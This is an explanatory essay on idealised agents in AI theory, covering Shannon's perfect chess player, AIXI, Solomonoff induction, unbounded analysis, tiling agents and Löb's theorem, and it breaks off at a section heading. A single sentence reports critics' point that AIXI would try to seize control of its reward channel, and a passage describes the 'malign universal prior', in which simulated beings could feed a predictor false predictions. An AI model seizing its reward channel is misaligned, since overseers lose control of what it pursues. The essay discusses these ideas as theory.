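# When are idealised omniscient and omnipotent agents useful models in AI research?

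## What an idealised agent is, and which limits it removes

In AI theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to pursue a goal. An idealised agent is a theoretical agent without one or more of the limits every real agent has. It may have unlimited computing power, know every fact about the world, or be able to bring about any outcome it chooses. Nobody can build such agents, but researchers use them to define good reasoning, prove bounds on what any machine could do, and look for dangers in designs for real systems.

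*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives an early example, a method of perfect play that takes only a few lines to state. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Every line ends because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from these results. A position is won for White if White is to move and at least one move leads to a won position, or if Black is to move and every move does. This gives the current position a value of +1, 0 or −1, and the machine picks a move that leads to the highest value available.

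No computer can play chess perfectly by searching every line of play. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and $10^{120}$ lines of play for a game of forty moves. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Shannon also considered a machine that looks up the right move for every position in a dictionary. It would play just as well and need almost no time, but the dictionary would have about $10^{43}$ entries. Some other games are much easier to play perfectly. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a simple rule in binary arithmetic identifies the winning positions, and Westinghouse had already built a machine that played it without error. Whether a perfect player is an idealisation therefore depends on the problem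 as well as the player.

Shannon soon turned to a weaker program that a real computer could run, and used the perfect player as a contrast. A human player finds a position with an extra queen an easy win, while one with an extra pawn may be very hard to win. To what Shannon called the "unlimited intellect" of game theory, both are simply won. Two such players would agree a draw, or one would resign, before the first move. Removing a limit from an agent also removes whatever exists only because of that limit, which in chess includes the difference between easy and hard wins and the need to play the game out.

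### Five limits

The most obvious limit that Shannon's perfect player lacks is the limit on computation. Real agents have a finite number of steps and a finite memory. An agent without this limit is an unbounded agent. The term refers only to computation, so an unbounded agent may still be ignorant of the world and have little power to affect it.

Knowing facts is different from knowing what they imply. In chess, nothing on the board is hidden, so a beginner who has learned the rules knows every fact about the position but can't tell whether it is won. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could still be ignorant of what is in the next room. Logical knowledge and computation are closely related, because computing is the usual way to find consequences. But they are not the same, since no computer program, however fast,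 can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Idealisation can also remove limits on an agent's power to act. An omnipotent agent chooses outcomes directly, whereas a real agent can only choose actions, such as moving a pawn or sending a message, whose outcomes depend on the rest of the world.

The last limit is that real agents are part of the world they reason about. Their computers draw power from it and take up space in it, and events in it can alter or destroy them. Many models remove this limit by placing the agent outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare such an agent to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player.

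Most of these limits would remain however far technology advanced. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an AI far more capable than large human organisations would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Physics limits the speed of computation and how much information a region of space can hold. Measurements have finite precision. Experiments on living organisms or economies run in real time unless someone can simulate them accurately, and rearranging matter takes time and energy. The paper adds that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

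Well-known idealised agents drop different limits from this list. The oldest one considered here comes from physics. In *Essay on probabilities*, Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every being at a single instant, and can analyse all these data. The future would be as plain to it as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace gave it no goal and no actions to take, so it is more a perfect knower than an agent.

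The agent of the Omni Test is at the opposite extreme. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky supposes that an AI suddenly knows all facts and can directly bring about any outcome, and he requires it to remain safe, or at least fail safely. The table below places these two agents beside Shannon's player and three other models. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that achieves the highest possible expected reward in a given environment. AIXI, an agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has to learn what its environment is. The perfect predictor comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a being foresees a person's choice of boxes and fills the boxes accordingly.

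| Model | Computation | Knowledge of facts | Knowledge of consequences | Power to act | Place in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's demon | Unlimited | Complete | Complete for the laws of nature | None | Left open |
| Shannon's perfect chess player | Vast but finite | Complete, since the board hides nothing | Complete for chess | Legal moves | Outside the game |
| Optimal policy in a known environment | Cost ignored | The environment's rules and probabilities, but not how chance will fall | Complete for that environment | Ordinary actions | Usually outside |
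| AIXI | Unlimited, beyond any computer | None at the start; it learns | Complete for its hypotheses | Ordinary actions | Outside |
| Newcomb's perfect predictor | Unspecified | What the chooser will do | Unspecified | Ordinary actions | Inside |
| Agent of the Omni Test | Unspecified | Complete | Complete, if truths of logic count as facts | Unlimited | Left open |

AIXI and the agent of the Omni Test both represent unlimited intelligence, but they have little else in common. AIXI has unlimited computation, but it starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and can do only what its actions allow, which may be no more than pressing one of two buttons. The agent of the Omni Test already knows everything and isn't limited to a set of actions. A result about one agent therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

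### Expected utility, updating and Solomonoff induction

Most of these models share a rule for choosing. Let $u(o)$ be the utility of an outcome $o$, a number for how good the outcome is by the agent's lights, and let $P(o \mid a)$ be the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action $a$. The expected utility of the action is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

and the rule is to take an action for which this number is highest. A certain gain of 1 beats a one-in-five chance of 4, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.8.

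The formula shows how omniscience differs from omnipotence. An omniscient agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, so for each action a single outcome has probability 1 and the sum reduces to one term. The agent is still limited to the best outcome that its actions can reach. An omnipotent agent's actions are the outcomes themselves, so it chooses the $o$ with the highest $u(o)$.

Agents that lack knowledge need a way to acquire it, and the standard one is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis $h$, called the prior. When data $d$ arrive, it multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, then rescales so that the results add up to one:

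$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

This rule fixes everything except the prior, and the prior matters a great deal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But $19^{16}$ functions fit the three observations, and $19^{15}$ of them give each possible output for 0. An agent that began by treating all functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the output for 0, however much computing power it has. One of the functions that fit is the cubic $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, with remainders taken after division by 19, and it returns 9 for 0. The agent can prefer 0 to 9 only if it favoured some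 functions over others before it saw any data.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, supplies such a preference. Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal computer can run. A program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next observation, the method discards the programs whose output contradicts the record so far. Then, for each possible next observation, it adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output it. In the example, "return the input" is a much shorter program than the cubic, so 0 gets far more weight than 9. Program lengths depend on the programming language, and philosophers dispute how much arbitrariness this introduces.

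Shannon's search is finite, so a large enough computer would complete it, but no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. That would require knowing whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will, and because of the halting problem, there is no general way to tell.

### AIXI

AIXI joins this method of prediction to the rule of expected utility. Time runs in steps. At step $i$ the agent takes an action $a_i$ and receives a percept $e_i$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_i$. Its goal is the largest possible sum of rewards up to a final step $m$. Wyeth and Hutter first write down the optimal policy for a known environment and then put a mixture of all programs in the place of that environment. Up to details of how one sets the weights, the action at step $t$ is

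$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal computer. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $p$ that outputs exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$ when given the actions $a_{1:m}$. Because $e_{1:m}$ includes the percepts that the agent has already received, any program that contradicts them is left out of the sum, which is how the formula performs Bayesian updating. The square bracket contains the rewards still to come. The alternating maximisations and sums to its left search through possible futures, much as Shannon's chess player does. The chess player takes the best of its own moves and then the opponent's reply that is worst for it. An environment is not generally an opponent, so AIXI instead takes the best action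 and then a weighted sum over the percepts that might follow. Finally, $\arg\max$ selects the first action of the best plan.

No term in the formula describes the actual world, which affects the calculation only through percepts. The formula also has no term for the computing resources this takes.

A toy example with three programs shows how the parts work. A machine has two levers, A and B, and each pull gives a reward. Real programs would be far longer, and AIXI would consider all of them.

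| Program | Length | Weight | Lever A pays | Lever B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 on every pull | 0 |
| $p_2$ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 on the first pull, 0 on the second, and so on in turn | 0 |
| $p_3$ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 on every pull | 4 on every pull |

The weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 when rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the agent inherits a record of two pulls of lever A, each of which paid 1. All three programs predicted the first payment, so it doesn't change the weights. The second payment contradicts $p_2$, so the agent discards $p_2$. Rescaling the remaining weights, 1/4 and 1/16, gives probabilities of 4/5 for $p_1$ and 1/5 for $p_3$.

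With one pull left, the agent pulls lever A, which pays 1 for certain, because lever B has an expected reward of only 4/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 4 = 0.8. With two pulls left, the agent pulls B first. If it pulled A first, it would learn nothing, because both programs predict the same payment, and its best expected total would be 2. Pulling B first shows which program is correct. With probability 1/5, B pays 4 and the agent pulls it again, for a total of 8. With probability 4/5, B pays nothing and the agent switches to A, for a total of 1. The expected total is therefore 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4.

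This agent has no built-in preference for novelty. It explores because information is useful while there is still time to act on it, and Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI in general stops exploring once it is certain enough. The example also shows two limits that unlimited computation does not remove. If $p_1$ is the true program, the agent wastes a pull and ends with 1, where an optimal policy for that environment would have collected 2. The agent reasoned correctly, but its record did not show which program was true. It also can never collect more reward than the levers give, whichever program is true.

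### Kinds of unrealistic assumption

All of these models make assumptions that are false of every real agent. Philosophers of science have long debated whether that is a defect, and much of the groundwork comes from a dispute in economics. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended the unrealistic assumptions of economic theory by arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had confused three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has too little effect to matter for the question being studied. A domain assumption restricts the theory to cases where the factor is absent. A heuristic assumption simplifies the theory while it is being developed and is meant to be dropped later.

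The same sentence can be used in all three ways. Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* gives the example "The economy is closed", which is false of nearly every country. It may mean that foreign trade has too little effect to matter for the question at hand. That is more plausible for the United States than for Finland, and for a rough forecast than for an exact one. It may also mean that the model applies only to economies with little or no trade, or that the model leaves trade out at first and adds it later.

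"The agent has unlimited computing power" can be read in the same three ways, and each reading needs a different defence. On the first, limits on computation make little difference to the conclusion, which requires evidence. On the second, the conclusion applies only to agents without such limits. Nobody will ever build such an agent, so in practice the claim has to be about agents whose shortage of computation no longer matters much, and this again requires evidence that the remaining limits make little difference. On the third, the limits are to be added back later, so the assumption needs only a research programme that might do so. This defence is much the easiest to give, but it establishes the least. Mäki observes that calling an assumption a first step describes scientific practice and does little to show that the omitted factor is unimportant in the world.

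Musgrave also conjectured that assumptions tend to weaken under criticism. A claim that something is negligible becomes a restriction of domain and then a mere heuristic, and no one notices because the wording stays the same. Arguments about idealised agents seem especially prone to this. A claim about what any sufficiently capable AI would do can weaken, one objection at a time, into a remark about a convenient starting point.

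A second distinction concerns the purpose of an idealisation. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealisation as the deliberate introduction of distortion into a theory. Galilean idealisation, in Weisberg's terms, distorts in order to make a problem tractable, and in the expectation that better methods will allow the distortion to be removed. Galileo studied falling bodies as if the air offered no resistance. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the factors that really produce the phenomenon and leaves out the rest for good. The usual example is Boyle's law for gases, which one can derive by supposing that molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure putting the collisions in would not change the predictions, so the simple model shows what matters and the fuller one would obscure it. (Weisberg's third kind is the use of several incompatible models side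 by side, as weather forecasters do.)

AIXI fits the Galilean pattern rather awkwardly. Ignoring the air makes a falling body's motion easier both to describe and to calculate. Ignoring the limits on computation lets mathematicians define AIXI in one line and prove theorems about it, but it also makes AIXI's behaviour impossible to compute, so faster computers will not remove the distortion. Those who treat AIXI as a minimalist model make the bolder claim that prediction and planning are the core of intelligence, and that the shortage of computation is a detail the model can leave out, like the collisions in the gas. Those who think that intelligence largely consists in coping with that shortage will say that the model omits the main cause.

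Some idealised agents may fit neither description. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue for a further kind of idealisation, with the Hawk-Dove game of evolutionary biology as their example. In the game, an infinite population of animals reproduces asexually, and the animals meet at random and either fight or back down. The game represents no actual species, and more realistic details would not improve it. Its purpose is to show that selection among individuals could produce restraint in combat, which biologists had thought required selection among groups. An idealised agent can similarly help show whether a certain kind of behaviour is possible in principle, but not how often it occurs or in which real systems.

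Philosophers disagree about whether an idealisation must be removable before researchers can justifiably rely on it. Luo and Chua (2026) think the usual account of removal is itself too idealised. Drawing on cases from physics, they distinguish at least three ways of checking an idealisation: within a single model, between models, and through measurement. They also relax the demand that the result be close to a fully realistic theory. By that standard, a model such as AIXI could support a conclusion about working programs without being turned into one, but researchers would still have to check its idealisations.

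## The case for solving a problem first with unlimited computing power

One defence of idealised agents is that assuming unlimited computing power tests whether people understand a problem. On this view, people who can't say how they would solve a problem with an infinitely large computer are confused about what the problem is. Yudkowsky calls this way of working unbounded analysis. Its goal is an unbounded solution, a fully specified program that would solve the problem if it ran on an impossibly large computer. This defence doesn't depend on real systems resembling idealised agents.

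A program can seem "fully specified" when it is not. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who believes that a chess program should pick the move with the greatest ideal goodness. The programmer writes the code that draws the board and reads in moves, and temporarily uses random numbers for the goodness of each move. The programmer later finds that the real calculation can't be written, because "ideal goodness" had a symbol and looked like a definition but gave no method of calculation. Trying to outline the program on a whiteboard could have revealed this sooner.

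### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

The standard example is Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 argument about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) retell his reasoning in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Gears can carry out the steps in Charles Babbage's calculating machine because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own moves did, its opponent's would not.

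Shannon's perfect player is a counterexample to Poe's argument. It can select a move without a prediction of the opponent's reply, because it evaluates every legal reply, and the rules determine what those are. The opponent's freedom makes the calculation longer, but each step is still as mechanical as in Babbage's machine. Poe noticed that the possible moves multiply, which is why chess takes so much computation, but he mistook this for proof that no machine could play it.

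Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a real machine because it sometimes lost. He thought that a principle good enough to win one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon called this a non sequitur, because a machine that wins occasionally is much easier to design than one that always wins. With unlimited computing power, however, Poe would have been close to the truth. A search that looks two moves ahead and one that never errs use the same procedure and differ only in how deep they search, and therefore in how much computation they need.

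Shannon's practical design kept that procedure but stopped the search after a fixed number of moves and estimated the results from there. The program scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula that counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. It then works backwards from these scores, as the perfect player does from the true results. In one of Shannon's diagrams, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

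Even with this outline, IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. Programmers needed faster machines and several new ideas, among them alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. An unbounded solution can therefore leave most of the work undone. Soares and Fallenstein claim only that it provides the concepts for describing the problem. For chess, these are trees and backtracking, and without them it would be hard to justify any confidence in a heuristic.

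Not all of the history of chess machines supports putting theory first. Shannon mentions a device that Torres y Quevedo built in 1914 to play the ending of king and rook against king. It followed explicit rules and forced checkmate however its human opponent played. So an engineer built a reliable machine for a small part of chess decades before Shannon wrote about the whole game. Soares and Fallenstein accept that application has often come before theory, but they claim that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can kill people. Chess can't establish this, since a bad chess program harms nobody. The claim also depends on the premise that trial and error won't be enough to make smarter-than-human systems safe.

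### What a computer the size of Jupiter could not do

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that used this test to choose problems. MIRI asked what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. In its main example, someone has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond (carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms) as possible. Nobody knew how to write a program that would make the computer do this.

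By contrast, MIRI regarded computer vision in 2015 as solved in principle, though it was far from solved in practice. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A version of AIXI restricted to programs below a certain length could learn to give the answers that score best. It needs only a predicted score from each program it uses as a hypothesis, so it never has to examine how those programs work.

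The diamond program does have to look inside its own model of the world, because it must find the carbon atoms there to count the diamonds in each possible future. It must also keep track of them when it learns more physics and the basic objects in its model become protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. More computing power would help it find a model that predicts well, but would not identify which part of the model is diamond. In this case the test separates the problem of limited computing power from the problem of defining diamond, as its supporters intend. A researcher who considered only ordinary computers might easily have confused the two.

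### Yudkowsky's four reasons

Yudkowsky gives four reasons for first solving a problem with unlimited computing power. The main one is that confusion is easiest to tackle in the simplest setting where it still arises. Deep Blue was far more complicated than Shannon's ideal player, and seeing its code without Shannon's outline would not have helped Poe understand how a machine could play chess. Another reason is that formal proposals have definite consequences. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward channel, nobody could reply that the proposal meant something else.

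Yudkowsky also suggests that more capable agents may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs had odd habits from their particular algorithms, while modern ones seem to a human observer just to make good moves. Lastly, the programs that researchers could run were often poor stand-ins for advanced AI. No algorithm of the time could reason freely about rewriting itself, and describing an agent that did so with unlimited computing power was easier than building a toy version.

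Some of these reasons are better supported than others. The points about confusion and communication concern the people doing the research, so they hold whatever future AI systems are like. The claim that capable agents lose their quirks is a conjecture about the systems themselves and needs evidence. The point about runnable programs was true about a decade ago but is much weaker now, because language models can reason in plain words about changes to their own code or training. Researchers can therefore run experiments on questions they could once study only in theory.

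### Problem relaxation

In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2020) arrives at a similar method by analogy with planning a drive. Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles doesn't start by looking for petrol stations, because they are everywhere. In an electric car, though, charging points might determine the whole route. Computing power and data are both growing quickly, so Wentworth proposes treating them like petrol stations and looking for the parts of AI safety that would stay hard even if both were unlimited.

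In a reply to a comment, Wentworth names the strategy problem relaxation: remove a constraint, solve the easier problem, and use the answer as a guide to the original one. The logic is simple. Let $F(d)$ be the set of programs that solve a problem and run within a computing budget $d$. A program that fits within a budget is still a solution when there is no budget, so

$$F(d)\subseteq F(\infty).$$

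Unlimited computing power can't make a problem harder. If nobody knows how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to solve it with limited power either, so the unlimited version is a good candidate for the hard part of the original problem. But an easy solution that relies on unlimited computing power may still be useless in practice, as Shannon's dictionary of chess positions was.

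Donald Hobson, commenting on the same post, gives a different reason for starting with unlimited computation. He argues that it lets researchers solve one part of a problem before the rest. Efficient algorithms usually approach some tidy behaviour as their resources grow, and the tidy version is easier to find. Brute-force search, for example, is a simpler idea than backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. The inclusion above doesn't prove this claim about how people discover things, and Torres y Quevedo's machine is a small exception to it.

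The inclusion also assumes that "solves the problem" means the same with and without the limit. In safety problems it may not, because computing power can enter twice, once as a resource for the designer and once as the strength of whatever the design has to withstand. Ciphers show the difference. While code-breakers have ordinary computers, a designer can choose among many good ciphers. If everyone has unlimited computing power, most of these fail, because a code-breaker can simply try every key. Let $F(d,s)$ be the designs that run within budget $d$ and remain safe against a system of strength $s$. Then

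$$F(d,s)\subseteq F(\infty,s),\qquad\text{but in general}\qquad F(d,s)\not\subseteq F(\infty,\infty).$$

Giving the designer unlimited computing power makes the problem easier, but giving it to the other system can make the problem harder. An argument that gives it to both can't rely on the logic of relaxation, because the resulting problem may not be easier than the original.

John Maxwell objects in the comments that some failures do not occur in existing algorithms but might appear with unlimited data and computation. His example is the "malign universal prior". Some fairly short programs that Solomonoff induction weighs may simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might realise that a predictor is using their universe as a hypothesis. They could then make their universe yield correct predictions until a false one served their purposes. No real predictor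 runs such simulations, so it is unclear how much anyone should worry. Maxwell thinks the key question is whether a failure comes from scaling up any algorithm or is specific to one.

Wentworth agreed that the failure of one algorithm with unlimited computing power doesn't show that a problem is hard. Removing the limit on computing power lets a designer use Solomonoff induction and perfect prediction, but doesn't require it. If a problem goes away without them, it is easy with unlimited resources, just as it is with realistic ones.

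The reply is correct about relaxation, but it abandons part of the original post. In that post, Wentworth recommended asking what would go wrong if a system's model of the world did use approximations of Solomonoff induction, and expected the remaining failures to be the hard ones. Because that question assumes a particular algorithm, the answers will include problems specific to that algorithm, whereas the question in the reply is whether any algorithm would work. The reply's argument also depends on the designer being free to leave computing power unused, which isn't the case if a rival decides how strong the other system is or if no weak system can do the task.

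### Agents that approve their successors

MIRI tried this method most thoroughly on the problem of tiling agents. The problem is to determine under what conditions an agent that is about to rewrite itself or build its replacement can justifiably approve a successor that has the same goals and reasons in much the same way. The agents are called "tiling" because these properties repeat from each agent to the next, like a tile across a floor.

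With unlimited computing power, the first agent can decide whether to approve a successor by simulating exactly what it would do in every situation and checking that the results are good. This is a complete solution in the unbounded setting. But the first agent must be larger than its successor to simulate it in full, and the successor must be larger than its own successor in turn. The method therefore works only for a line of agents that keep shrinking, and not for the interesting case of an agent that makes itself more capable.

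Soares and Fallenstein argue more generally that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in all cases, it would already know the successor's choices, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. Any trust in a smarter successor must therefore come from abstract reasoning about how it chooses. This requirement is called the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds better than one's own. *Vingean reflection* points out that people already reason this way about machines such as Deep Blue. Its programmers ran it against Kasparov without knowing what moves it would make, but they were justified in believing that it was trying to win because they knew how it searched.

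Yudkowsky uses the simulating agent to illustrate the first of two pitfalls in unbounded analysis, simplifying away the confusing part of a problem. One sign of this mistake is that the paper is too easy to write. The remedy is to state exactly what the simplification removed and add it back as a condition on any solution. Here, the condition is that the first agent must approve its successor without knowing the successor's particular actions. The example also shows that relaxation can miss a hard problem. Tiling looks easy by Wentworth's criterion because unlimited computation solves it, and the hard part becomes clear only after someone objects to that solution.

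The other pitfall is to put the confusing part into a term that nobody has defined. Suppose a theorist has an agent that calculates the value of its actions well so long as they leave the agent itself alone, and wants to extend it to actions that might alter or destroy its hardware. The theorist could write

$$V(a)=V_{\text{outside}}(a)+R(a),$$

where $R(a)$ is the expected utility of everything that action $a$ does to the agent's own workings. The formula looks complete, but no one can write the program, because no one has said how to calculate $R$. For a tiling agent the gap would be total, since the decision to rewrite itself falls entirely within $R$. The programmer with the ideal goodness of chess moves had made the same mistake.

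### How Löb's theorem blocks the obvious solution

The next attempt meets the extra condition by having agents rely on proof. Each agent uses a formal system $T$, which includes ordinary arithmetic, and acts only after finding a proof in $T$ that the action will achieve its goal $G$. It has unlimited time to search for proofs. A successor with the same system and rule seems as trustworthy as any successor could be.

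Let $b$ be the statement that the successor takes a particular action, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The parent agent reads its successor's code and reasons as follows.

1. The successor takes the action only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal. So if $b$ is true, then $\Box(b\to G)$.
2. To conclude that the goal really will be achieved, the parent must get from "$T$ proves $b\to G$" to $b\to G$ itself.
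3. The parent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs $\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$ for every action open to the successor.

The last line means that $T$ is right whenever it proves a statement of this kind. The parent uses $T$, so it presumably ought to believe this. But by Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. The parent can therefore trust its successor's proof about an action only if $T$ also proves $b\to G$ itself, that is, that the successor either won't take the action or will achieve the goal if it does. The parent would need such a proof for every action. That amounts to settling the successor's choices in advance, which the Vingean principle ruled out.

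Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a twelve-line proof of the theorem, which the table below condenses. The proof relies on a self-referential sentence $\psi$ meaning "if $T$ proves this sentence, then $\varphi$".

| Step | What $T$ proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$ | Assumption |
| 2 | $\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi)$ | Construction of $\psi$ |
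| 3 | $\Box\psi\to(\Box\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi)$ | From 2, since $T$ can prove that it draws the consequences of what it proves |
| 4 | $\Box\psi\to\Box\Box\psi$ | $T$ can verify that a proof is a proof |
| 5 | $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$ | From 3 and 4 |
| 6 | $\Box\psi\to\varphi$ | From 5 and 1 |
| 7 | $\psi$ | From 6 and 2 |
| 8 | $\Box\psi$ | Step 7 is a proof of $\psi$, and $T$ can verify it |
| 9 | $\varphi$ | From 8 and 6 |

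In the table, $\varphi$ can be any sentence. If it is a contradiction, step 1 is the statement that $T$ never proves a contradiction, and step 9 is a proof of one. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The argument also applies outside arithmetic. The most widely used logics of knowledge and belief describe idealised reasoners, who believe every consequence of their beliefs and always know what they believe. Ahrenbach shows that these logics become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs, and develops two weaker logics that avoid the theorem.

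### Ways round the obstacle

The parent can approve a successor whose formal system is weaker than its own. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with an added axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can trust one that uses $T_4$, but after five replacements the sequence reaches $T_0$ and has to stop. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff obtained this result in 2013, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes it as a sequence of agents with successively weaker theories.

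*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests another way to avoid the problem, which is to make the second agent an assistant that only proves theorems and let the first agent decide what to do with them. This leaves an easier question of trust that the paper has a method for answering, but there is no longer a successor that acts on its own judgement.

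In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, asked a group to review some of MIRI's papers, and some reviewers doubted that the obstacle mattered for real AI. One expected real agents to reason by heuristics and use logic only where it helped, and suggested that agents that did rely on proof could add axioms of self-trust up to any finite depth. Another thought that a probabilistic agent could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs, and would probably never face the problem.

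Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with much of this, including that humans more or less trust themselves, and also expected sound probabilistic reasoning to avoid the difficulty. Soares argued that the aim was never to build agents out of theorem provers, so adding enough axioms would address only a symptom of the underlying problem, which was that the best existing models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves. But Soares did not accept that heuristics make the problem irrelevant, because heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either.

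That last argument seems too quick, because an approximation can succeed by dropping the feature that makes the ideal fail, which here is the demand for proof. An agent that is 99% confident in its successor's reasoning has not asserted the principle that Löb's theorem rules out. But using probabilities does not automatically help, since Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. The obstacle is strong evidence about agents that demand certainty, but much weaker evidence about the AI systems people are likely to build.

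Yudkowsky answered the suspicion that the obstacle is an artefact of logic with a challenge to show how probabilistic reasoning removes it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up that challenge. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they study agents that maximise expected utility by a rule called updateless decision theory. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

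In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, and they call the result "not very satisfying". A single calculation fixes the whole policy, so the agent has no later self that it needs to trust. This is the same pitfall as with the simulating agent, although here the theorists noticed it themselves.

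An agent that makes each choice separately can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a green or red button twice, and remembers nothing of the first press when it makes the second. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other self will press red, it presses red too. One theorem assumes that such traps never occur. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself because of the assumption, not because of how it decides.

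Their best result uses finer assumptions and allows only very limited self-modification. The agent knows the rule it will use to choose later, but not what it will choose. It must still know how valuable that choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. They think this almost violates the Vingean principle, and that a realistic theorem will need a theory of agents with limited computation. Assuming unlimited computing power is awkward here, because the problem arises only when the parent cannot compute everything its successor will do.

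## The case for the ideal agent as the upper limit of machine intelligence

Hutter, Legg and Wyeth regard AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, which real systems can approach but never pass. This is a stronger claim than saying that idealised agents help researchers think clearly. If they are right, some theorems about AIXI also limit what future machines can do.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) describes two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. Researchers can extrapolate from today's systems, although superintelligence may turn out to be very different from the trend. They can also start from the theoretical limit, using the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent. The paper compares this theory to thermodynamics, which limits how efficient any engine can be but doesn't tell engineers how to build a modern one.

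Wyeth thinks the most direct way to understand real superintelligent systems is to analyse agents similar to AIXI. A superintelligence that reasons by Bayesian updating needs a broad prior and something to maximise, so it must resemble AIXI in structure. In the series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes the theory of AIXI as a central paradigm for the mathematical study of agents. Wyeth also calls on researchers to state AIXI's supposed failings rigorously within that theory, and expects that many of them can be repaired or won't arise in practice. The argument assumes that a superintelligence would be roughly Bayesian, which is true of AIXI by definition but is an empirical question for trained neural networks.

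### The Legg-Hutter measure

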